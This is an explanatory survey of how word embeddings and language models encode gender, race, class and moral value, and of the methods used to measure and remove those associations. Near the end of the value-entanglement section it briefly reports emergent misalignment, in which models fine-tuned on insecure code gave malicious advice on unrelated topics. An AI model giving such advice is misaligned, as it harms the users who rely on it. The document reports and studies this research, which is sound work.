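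"Homemaker" was still the best of the words that the program could return, so that result does reflect the vector space. But small changes in wording can change the answer. "He is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse", while the same question with "man" and "woman" gave "gynecologist", perhaps because the calculation reflected the sex of the patients. Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a team that accidentally ran a query about race backwards and still found an answer that seemed to confirm its hypothesis. When Nissim and colleagues repeated the queries from a later version of that team's paper, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average among the answers.

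Scores for a whole set of words are better evidence than hand-picked examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations along the line from "she" to "he", and the scores correlated at 0.51 with workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The vectors also reflected associations that writers leave unsaid. "Male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they didn't expect, so a simple count of the two phrases would make nursing look like a male job. Word2vec compares all the contexts of each word, and it placed "nurse" nearer to the female words.

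### The Word Embedding Association Test

Another group borrowed its method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they respond faster when two ideas that they associate, such as flowers and pleasantness, share a key. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the response times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets the score

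s(w) = meanₐ cos(w, a) − mean_b cos(w, b)

where a runs over the words in A and b over the words in B. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is the calculation for two flowers and two insects, with invented cosines.

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
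| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.16, so d is about 1.9. To check whether chance could produce such a result, the test splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be split in only six ways, including the original one, so the probability can't fall below one in six. With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 splits.

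The effect size of 1.9 is more than twice the 0.8 that psychologists call large, but d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are. If every cosine in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9. When the two groups are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, with word lists from published psychological studies.

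| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
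| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Every association tested came out in the expected direction. The effect sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because one column reflects variation among people and the other variation among words. The comparison left out some of the African American names from the original study because they were too rare, even in a web corpus of 840 billion words.

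Caliskan and colleagues also scored the vectors for 50 occupations by their closeness to female rather than male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The team suggests that people may absorb some prejudice simply by learning a language, and that researchers should rule this out before looking for other causes. The agreement between cosines and response times fits that idea, but it would also appear if people got their prejudices elsewhere and then expressed them in the text.

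Later researchers kept the design with four sets of words and adapted it to newer models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists versions for sentences, words in context and images, and the Python package *FairLangProc* (2025) still includes the original test. Cosines are more of a problem in newer models because the vectors tend to crowd into a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. Some researchers therefore isolate one semantic dimension before measuring anything, according to *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026). *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* proposes whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

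*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) tested 19 models from the MTEB leaderboard for stereotyped associations with gender, age and wealth, and found stronger associations in higher-ranked models, with a correlation of 0.79. Part of the reason is probably that the higher-ranked models also had clearer directions for the three concepts, since a model with no clear gender direction can't place "nurse" on it. Uriot then tried to correct the associations by adding a sentence to the text. The embeddings readily reflected "This person is a woman", but adding "This person's gender is unknown" often failed to make them neutral.

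### A century of social class

A direction through the space can also show what people associate with wealth. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built one from pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor", "affluence" and "poverty", and "priceless" and "worthless". They subtracted the second word of each pair from the first and averaged the results:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

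Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the vectors for the rich word and the poor word in pair i. A word's score is its cosine with D. "Golf" and "tennis" score towards the rich end, "boxing" and "camping" towards the poor end, and "baseball" close to zero. Averaging many pairs reduces the influence of meanings specific to one pair, such as "poor" in the sense of "bad".

To check the method, the team asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words, including foods, sports, jobs and kinds of music, on scales from 0 to 100, such as how working class or upper class a steak is. The correlation between these ratings and the scores from three sets of word vectors was 0.53 to 0.58 for class, 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.27 to 0.75 for race. A correlation of 0.55 means that the scores account for about 30% of the variation in the ratings, so the rich–poor line is a rough guide to what people think. The team also checked the method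 on historical text, using word ratings that 30 college students gave in the 1950s, and found a positive correlation on all 20 scales.

Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate model on each decade of the twentieth century, using text from Google's scanned books, which cover about 6% of all books ever published. They built further directions for education, cultivated taste, status, morality, gender, and the difference between owners and workers, and measured the angles between them.

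Most of the angles hardly changed in a hundred years. Affluence stayed close to cultivated taste and status. It had little to do with whether someone owned a business or worked in one, although sociologists since Marx have treated that distinction as central to class. Affluence also leaned slightly towards the feminine, even though men had most of the money. In the first decade of the century, the words at the rich end included "perfume" and "jewels", which fits the old observation that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters.

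Education was the exception. It was only weakly linked to affluence at the start of the century, but by the 1990s it was more closely linked than any of the other directions. In the first half of the century, education was linked to affluence only through its association with cultivated taste. Among words that scored the same for cultivated taste, those that scored higher for education tended to score slightly lower for affluence. By the end of the century, education had a strong link to affluence that didn't depend on cultivated taste.

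Individual words moved much more than the directions did. The correlation between words' scores on a direction was mostly above 0.9 for consecutive decades, but only 0.6 to 0.7 between the first decade and the last. At the owner end of the owner–worker direction, "lords", "governor" and "bishop" were replaced by "speculator" and "mogul". Studies of stereotypes have found a similar pattern. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) describes an analysis in which the traits linked to social groups changed a lot over time, while the average positivity of those traits often stayed about the same. Researchers have since applied these methods to text in other languages, as in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025).

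Some of the results are hard to interpret. By the end of the century, "patient" and "expectancy" were among the strongest words at the worker end, and Kozlowski and colleagues warn against inventing an explanation. They also limit their conclusions to a "literary public", since poor people seldom got their words into books. They dropped race from the historical analysis, a large omission in a history of class in America, because the correlation of 0.27 came from the book vectors. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and much of the corpus is technical writing.

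### A harm or a record

Bolukbasi and colleagues treated such associations as a product defect. They imagined a search engine that uses word vectors to find computer science students. If "computer programmer" is closer to "John" than to "Mary", the engine will rank John's page above an otherwise identical page for Mary. They considered the objection that the vectors merely reflect society, and that one should therefore "debias society rather than word embeddings". They answered that computer systems should at least not amplify the problem, and that developers should prefer neutral vectors when in doubt.

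Kozlowski and colleagues treat the associations in word vectors as data. Word vectors contain harmful stereotypes because the culture does, so a sociologist who removes them also removes evidence about the culture. Nelson and Einhorn's *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* describes a line of research that grew from this view. For example, Nelson used narratives from the nineteenth-century American South to compare how Black and white women were portrayed. Both groups were closer to domestic life than men were, but Black women were closer to the economy and white women to high culture. Removing those differences would make the model useless for studying a slave society.

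Most of this disagreement is about how the vectors are used. The gender scores of occupations have a correlation of 0.90 with the real share of women in them. For a historian this is a sign of quality, but it is a concern in a program that ranks job applicants, because the program could count a woman's sex against her wherever few women had worked before. Both sides can be right about the same vectors, as long as nobody uses vectors made for one purpose for the other.

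But the cultural reading also includes the claim that the vector space records a culture accurately, and the evidence for this is mixed. Associations in the space match surveys well for gender, moderately for class and unreliably for race. With word vectors, the researcher picks the corpus and so knows roughly whose culture the space records. Nelson and Einhorn argue that large language models have lost this advantage, because they pool text from so many communities and periods that their associations no longer belong to any identifiable group. The case for treating associations as a cultural record is therefore weaker for newer models, but the worry about harm still applies.

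### Taking the direction out

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender by projection. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the differences, and found the main direction g that those differences share. They then deleted that component from every word that they considered neutral:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The dot product w · g is how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction, and dividing by the length makes the new vector as long as the old one. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

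Debiasing word vectors requires a cultural judgement about which words are gender-neutral. The team started with 218 words that it considered gendered by definition, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the vocabulary. It treated the rest as neutral. The team acknowledges that the choice is partly subjective and gives "rabbi" as a hard case, because Reform congregations recognise women as rabbis.

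The method worked in the team's own tests. Workers called 6% of the top 150 analogies stereotypes, down from 19%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician", and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in the debiased vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother", and used a program to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without any gender labels. The clusters matched the original split for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it identified the original gender association of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. Another group's method, which debiased the vectors during training, did no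 better, since a classifier still reached 97% accuracy on the same kind of test.

Removing the gender direction from word vectors can leave stereotyped words close together, because that direction may account for only a small part of their similarity. Suppose the unit-length vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.6, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Removing that direction reduces their dot product by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, to 0.51. After rescaling, the cosine is 0.51/0.91, or about 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

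These tests used the most extreme words. In Google's news vectors, the male end includes "training camp" and "knee surgery" and the female end includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", so the clusters may partly separate sport from clothing and motherhood, subjects nobody would want to erase. But a program can still use such associations to discriminate, and deleting one direction does little to stop it. Gonen and Goldberg call gender analogies "party tricks" and worry more about a program that never uses an applicant's sex but learns to favor applicants whose words and hobbies resemble those of the men a company hired before.

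### The unmarked group

A line between two poles works best if the poles differ only in the quality being measured. One argument from 2026 is that the poles used for race differ in other ways too. Sociologists have long observed that in many Western countries, public language refers to white people simply as "people", "families" or "voters", while other groups get a label. Everyday words then become associated with the unlabelled group, and names typical of that group lie nearer the centre of the space. Because of this effect, called normative-pole skew, a line from African to European names will put almost any word on the European side, whatever the word means.

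Suppose that "table" has a cosine of 0.15 with the average European name and 0.05 with the average African name, and that "grief" has cosines of 0.22 and 0.12. Subtracting the European cosine from the African one gives both words a score of −0.10. The position of the names alone produces both scores, but someone who takes zero as neutral would conclude that the text links tables and grief to Europeans.

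Tests on three sets of English word vectors support the argument to different degrees. In vectors trained on Wikipedia and general news, the corpus that looks the most neutral, at least 99% of 180 everyday words fell on the European side. The tilt was much smaller in vectors trained on American or South African news. In the American ones it mostly turned slightly the other way for rarer words, so word frequency probably matters a good deal there. The choice of words is another weakness, because the raters who helped select the 180 words as neutral hardly agreed on which words were neutral.

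Uneven spread causes a second distortion. If the cosines with African names vary much more from word to word than those with European names, the African names determine most of the ranking, even though the lists are equally long. This happened in the American news vectors, and the reverse happened in the South African ones.

Some of the earlier results don't depend on the midpoint. A shift that affects every word equally cancels out of a WEAT score, because the test compares two groups of target words. Such a shift also doesn't change the correlations between a direction and a survey, but it does undermine claims about which side of zero a single word falls on. A researcher can guard against this by scoring a set of neutral words first, or by reporting a word's closeness to each pole separately. Uneven spread is harder to correct for because it also changes the order of the words.

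### Word lists and what the scores predict

All of these measures start from lists of words that a researcher chose. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared ten word pairs by how well each sorted 100 words that workers considered male or female by definition. "She" and "he" sorted 92% correctly, and "Mary" and "John" only 75%. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which re-ran earlier experiments on such lists, gives three sources of instability: which words are on the list, how similar they are to each other, and how the researcher pairs them. For models that process whole sentences, the researcher also has to choose a sentence to put each word in. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) questions whether sentences meant to add no meaning, such as "This is a nurse", are really neutral.

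Kozlowski and colleagues found their results much steadier. Directions built from 10 pairs and from 40 gave similar results, and the exact pairing made little difference. This is partly because they averaged the differences between paired words, and rearranging the same words into new pairs doesn't change that average. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method does depend on the pairing. But averaging can't correct a slant that a whole list shares. Kozlowski and colleagues took their opposites from thesauri, and one of their words for being poor was "penurious", which poor people seldom call themselves.

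Associations in word vectors may also fail to predict how a system built on them behaves. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with errors in hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a word like "she" refers to), in English and Spanish. The scores did not correlate with the errors. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) attributes part of this result to the word lists, because the WEAT scores and the tasks had measured different biases. With lists taken from the tasks themselves, the correlation was moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech.

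That result makes sense, since a coreference system has to link "she" to an occupation, and WEAT measures almost the same link. Detecting hate speech depends on many other things. Even for coreference, there was a gap of around 0.1 in the system's accuracy score when the WEAT score was zero. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that several other groups have found weak or inconsistent relations of this kind, and that some researchers advise testing only the finished application and not measuring the embedding space at all. That goes too far for someone who studies culture, but it is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a search engine or a hiring tool treats people fairly.

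## Good and bad as directions in the space

The directions in the previous section compared groups of people, such as women with men or rich with poor. A direction can also run from worse to better, for example from "cruel" to "kind" or from "foolish" to "wise". A person can be kind without being wise, but people's ratings of words on such scales correlate strongly, and the same correlation appears inside language models.

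### Evaluation, potency and activity

The American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues studied this overlap in the 1950s with a questionnaire called the semantic differential. Respondents see a word such as "winter" and mark where it falls between two opposites, such as warm and cold, soft and hard, or ugly and beautiful. Some pairs don't literally apply, since a season can't be kind or cruel, but people still answer, and their answers show what they associate with the word.

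The answers are highly redundant. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and people who call something strong also tend to call it big. When two scales overlap like this, one combined score can replace both. If the scales vary equally and have a correlation of r, the combined score keeps (1 + r)/2 of their total variation, so with a correlation of 0.8 it keeps 90%. Osgood's group reduced ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales in this way, and found that three dimensions were enough to reproduce the ratings with little loss.

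Osgood's group named the three dimensions evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation comes first because it accounts for more of the differences between words than either of the others. Once you know whether people think well or badly of a thing, you can predict many of their other answers about it. The group found the same three dimensions in many countries, though people who share them can still disagree about which things are good.

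### The same structure in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's dimensions in a language model's embedding matrix, the table that contains a starting vector for each word before the model processes any context. These vectors are therefore more like older word vectors than the passage embeddings that search engines use.

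The human data came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States, who rated words on scales such as kind–cruel. The team kept 301 words and 28 scales, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. For each scale, the team built a direction from ten pairs of antonyms and scored the words along it. This was the same method as in the earlier work on social class, except that the team first scaled the difference between the two word vectors in each pair to the same length, so that every pair counted equally.

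The main tests used three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The correlation between a word's score and its human rating ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between the scales matched better. Scales that went together in the survey also went together in the model, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two patterns for the mid-sized model. Many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, while two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The space therefore had enough dimensions for the scales to overlap much less than they did.

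Three dimensions captured between 40% and 55% of the variation in the models' scores. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three dimensions would have captured about 11%. In every model size, the first dimension was good against bad. The second ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy, where Osgood had found potency. The third was roughly activity. The resemblance to Osgood's results is therefore strongest for evaluation and weakest for potency.

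The choice of scales probably makes the picture look neater than it is. The team dropped 12 of the survey's 40 scales, some because they nearly duplicated others. It dropped liberal–conservative because the ratings varied too much, and deserving–undeserving because it couldn't find enough antonyms. Those are sound statistical reasons, but one would expect Americans to disagree about what is good on scales like these. The three dimensions therefore describe only the judgements that were stable enough to measure.

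### Moving a word along one direction

If two directions have a positive cosine, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Suppose the directions for "beautiful" and "kind" have a cosine of 0.3, and "winter" is at right angles to both. If "winter" is moved along the "beautiful" direction by 0.35 of its length and then rescaled to its original length, its cosine becomes 0.33 with "beautiful" and 0.10 with "kind".

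Kozlowski and colleagues made shifts of this size in the models and checked whether the answers changed. They asked, for instance, whether the model associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and measured the probability of each answer before and after the shift. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the answer "kind" more likely. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma models, and the pattern was somewhat weaker in two other model families.

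A developer who corrects a single association along one direction, as researchers did when they removed gender from word vectors, will also change a word's standing on related qualities. Earlier researchers had mostly treated such side effects as random, but these results suggest that a developer can estimate them in advance from the cosines.

### The moral direction

Some researchers have looked for a direction that stands for right and wrong in particular. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, borrowed the idea from the gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in word vectors. Actions don't come in neat opposite pairs like "she" and "he", so the team used a list of verbs that an earlier study had ranked as good, neutral or bad, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal". It put each verb into several questions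 of the form "Should I lie?", computed an embedding for each question with a version of BERT trained on whole sentences, and averaged them. The moral direction m is the line along which these averages differ most. The score of any other phrase, with embedding u, is the dot product

score(u) = u · m

which the team then divided by the largest score it found, so that "killing people" gets −1.

To check the scores, the team asked 29 students and 234 online participants from various countries to answer 117 questions such as "Should I kill time?" with yes or no. The students' answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the moral direction, and the online group's had a correlation of 0.79. In the table, a human score of 1 means everyone said yes, −1 means everyone said no, and 0 means the group was evenly split.

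| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

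The direction captures more than the verb, since it separates killing time from killing people. It also ranked the more acceptable statement higher in 84% of 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. But a high correlation is easier to get when many of the actions are as clear-cut as murder and greeting a friend. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the scores poorly predict people's answers within the good actions or within the bad ones.

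Among the contested cases, the direction scores eating meat almost the same as eating people, while the students were split on eating meat and the online group mostly approved of it. On owning a gun for self-defence, the direction matches the students but not the online group. A single direction gives each question one score, which doesn't show whether groups of people disagree about it. Schramowski and colleagues note that BERT learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, so the norms are probably those of English-speaking writers. They also warn against using the scores as moral advice.

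The direction is also less prominent in the space than its name suggests. It accounted for about a quarter of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the team repeated the procedure with random verbs, the main direction accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated at best moderately with human answers. Another sentence model, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, had no single clear moral direction. So the method finds a direction between good and bad actions when a researcher supplies both, but that doesn't make morality a main axis of the whole space.

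The team used the direction as a filter on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. At each step, the filter discarded possible next words that would push the text's score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the chance that an already toxic prompt would lead to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. But eating meat scores −0.6, so the same filter would presumably also steer GPT-2 away from text about eating meat.

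### One moral direction in five languages

If the moral direction comes from English text, a model trained on many languages might apply English norms to all of them. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tested this in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared XLM-R, a multilingual model, with a separate model for each language.

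With simple averages of word-level vectors, the moral direction's correlations with the human answers ranged from −0.30 to 0.70, and most were near zero. The team then trained the models on sentence pairs labelled for inference, and the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages. Those pairs were translations of one English dataset, which may have made the languages more alike.

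Moral scores from the separate models agreed closely across languages, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. German and Chinese scores agreed with English scores slightly more in the multilingual model than in the separate models, which is a weak sign of English influence. Scores agreed much more closely across languages in a version of XLM-R trained to give translations nearby positions. They agreed with one another more than any model's scores agreed with the human answers, so Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that this training more or less removed cultural differences from the moral scores.

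The high agreement doesn't show that the five cultures share the same morals. Few cultures approve of stealing, and the list of actions wasn't designed to bring out differences. The human answers also came from the original study, which had collected none specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. Hämmerl and colleagues then looked for differences in film subtitles by examining the translated sentence pairs whose scores were furthest apart. Most of the large gaps were mistakes. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It scored "I'll strangle you!" at −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. In Czech, it scored sentences about crowbars as very good and sentences about generosity as bad.

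The team also scored statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had to simplify the more complex statements and reword others, because the models tended to react to single negative words rather than the whole statement. Even then, no model's scores matched the average answers from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. Some of the mismatch may come from using national averages, because answers in the three Western countries varied more within each country than between them.

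Later studies asked chatbots for moral judgements instead of measuring directions. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that the answers differ by language, and cites this as evidence that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms. But a difference between languages is not enough to support that conclusion, as the strangling example shows. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested several models on moral dilemmas. Their choices also varied by language, but sometimes differed greatly from people's preferences.

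### Value entanglement

The moral direction, which runs from bad deeds to good deeds, might represent good and bad in general rather than morality specifically. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models confuse moral value with two other kinds of value, grammatical correctness and price, a confusion the paper calls "value entanglement".

They began with 17 actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. For the grammar test, they wrote four versions of each, from a correct sentence to one with four or more errors, such as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." For the price test, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the person donating a kidney notices a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. Each test had 68 sentences, in which the morality of the action was independent of the grammar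 or the price.

In the grammar test, one group of people rated the morality of the sentences and another rated their grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). When Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, did both tasks, the correlation was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while people rated it 8.22. In the price test, the correlation between the model's morality and price ratings was 0.73.

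The next table shows how much morality influenced the grammar and price ratings of a range of models. It uses human morality ratings for the grammar results and each model's own morality ratings for the price results. The last column shows how closely the price ratings followed the logarithm of the real price.

| Model | Grammar with morality | Price with morality | Price with real price |
|---|---|---|---|
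| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Recent closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, didn't confuse grammar with morality. Two of the cheaper ones, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, still confused morality with price, while larger models from the same families avoided both mistakes. Across all the models, however, parameter count had almost no correlation with either confusion, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that the way their developers trained them matters.

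Bad deeds lowered the ratings for grammar and price, but bad grammar and cheap watches did not change the moral ratings.

Cho and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of crimes are both unusual, but the grammar effect persisted after the team controlled for each sentence's probability. Crimes are also unpleasant to read about, so the team wrote new sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral, such as one about a hot bath and one about a dead rat. Pleasantness influenced the grammar ratings much less than morality did. The result for price was less clear. In Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness correlated at 0.85 with the price ratings, higher than morality did. In a further test that weakened the link between pleasantness and morality, morality still had an effect of its own.

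The price results are weaker than the grammar results for other reasons too. No people rated the prices, so the study can't show that people would do better. Some sentences mention a second thing that costs money, such as counterfeit medicine alongside a clock, and a model may have rated the medicine instead of the clock.

The effects also depended on the prompt. When it defined economic value as independent of moral connotations, the effect remained significant in only five of the 19 models that had confused morality with price. For OLMo 3.1, it fell from 0.89 to 0.01. With a prompt to reason step by step first, the effect remained in four of the 19, and the grammar effect disappeared in all 11 models that had shown it. Most of these models can evidently separate the kinds of worth with such prompts, but don't do so by default.

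### Inside the models

Ratings alone can't show whether the kinds of worth share a direction. Cho and colleagues therefore examined activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer while processing a text, in several open models. They subtracted the average activation for 48 bad deeds from the average for 48 good ones and used the difference as the moral direction. They built directions for grammar and price in a similar way.

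In Qwen2.5 7B, a sentence's position on the moral direction correlated with its position on the grammar direction at up to 0.75. The correlation with price varied by layer, from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 in a middle one. This reversal makes it unlikely that the model represents everything good along a single direction that stays the same across layers.

The team then intervened on the moral direction, using the formula

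x′ = x − α (x · d) d

where x is the activation and d is the moral direction with length 1. With α = 1, this removes the moral component, as in the work on gender. That didn't reliably change even the moral ratings, so the team used α = 2, which reverses the component instead of removing it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and those of people fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones, and the correlation of the price ratings with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change. This is good evidence that moral content was interfering with the other two judgements, though nobody would want to fix a model's grammar ratings by scrambling its morals.

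These experiments used language models that write text. In a smaller test, Cho and colleagues examined two embedding models that companies sell for search, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's Gemini embedding-001. They built the grammar direction by contrasting phrases such as "grammatical" and "well written" with "ungrammatical" and "poorly written", and did the same for morality and price. In OpenAI's model, the sentences' grammar scores had a correlation of 0.14 with human ratings of grammar and 0.68 with human ratings of morality. In Google's model, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.59. Google's model also mixed morality with price, while OpenAI's did not.

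Ranking essays by their closeness to "well written" in such a space might therefore favour essays about kind people over essays about murderers. One reason may be that these embeddings hold little information about grammar. Training for search rewards a model for matching a misspelled query to the right page, which may teach it to ignore errors. If so, "well written" and "poorly written" differ mainly as praise and blame, and the direction between them measures approval.

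### A distortion or a feature of language

Kozlowski and colleagues regard the overlap between kinds of worth as a feature of human language that models have learned correctly. Their main evidence is that people's ratings overlap in the same pattern. They also tried whitening the vectors, which reduces the overlap. If the overlap were noise, whitening should have brought the scores closer to the human ratings, but the average correlation with those ratings fell by about 20%. The test isn't decisive, because whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors barely differ, and those may hold mostly noise.

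Some of Cho and colleagues' own results fit this view. The overlap was already present in models trained only to predict text, before any training on human preferences. The researchers suggest that it begins with the word "good", which English speakers apply to deeds, sentences and objects alike.

The human correlation, however, is 0.05, so people do not think a sentence about a crime is worse English. Reversing the moral direction made the models' ratings more accurate, and the strongest models reach human-like ratings without confusing immoral content with bad English. A system therefore doesn't need this confusion to understand language.

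The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the participants did different tasks. People asked whether winter is kind or cruel have only associations to go on, so they link one good quality with another, whereas people judging grammar can apply rules and set those associations aside. The overlap can therefore accurately reflect people's associations and still cause errors when a program uses one direction to measure one kind of worth. That accuracy doesn't make a shared scale desirable, and some social theorists object to measuring different kinds of worth on one scale at all.

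Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap could also explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If many kinds of good lie close together, training that reverses one could reverse the others. The team has not yet tested this explanation.

A chatbot that reasons before it answers can correct for the association, and the larger chatbots seem to do so, but text embeddings are used without a later step that could correct it. A search engine compares the stored vectors as they are, and a researcher who scores documents along a line from "poor" to "excellent" measures whatever kinds of approval that line combines. So far the evidence for this in search models comes from two products and 136 English sentences, but it is easy to check for. Before trusting such a line, a researcher can use it to score texts that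 differ in the intended quality but not in how admirable their subjects are.

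## How far meaning differs between languages

Most of the directions described so far came from English text, or from test material that researchers had translated from English. But many current models place dozens or hundreds of languages in one space, where a sentence and its translation should lie close together. Even when two languages have words for the same things, this works without loss only if they also organise meaning in the same way, so that two words that are close in Polish have translations about equally close in English.

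Researchers have looked for differences in meaning by asking speakers of different languages to group or rate words, and by training a separate embedding space on text in each language and comparing the distances between words. Others argue that separately trained models still learn much the same structure.

### Grouping by category or by relationship

In a triad task, people see three things and choose the two that go together. Given "monkey", "panda" and "banana", some people pick the monkey and the panda because both are animals, while others pick the monkey and the banana because monkeys eat bananas. In 1972 the psychologist Chiu gave children a similar task with pictures. American children tended to group by category, while Chinese children tended to group by relationship, for example putting a mother with a child because she takes care of it.

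Psychologists often test each group in its own language, though, so a difference between groups may come from the wording of the test. The English word "pride", for instance, has two Chinese translations, one usually negative and the other always positive. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) separated the effects of culture and language by testing bilinguals. They gave ten triads of simple words to 43 European American students at the University of Michigan and 250 Chinese students in Michigan and Beijing. The Americans took the test in English, and the researchers randomly assigned each Chinese student to English or Chinese. A student's score was the number of pairs they matched by relationship minus the number they matched by category.

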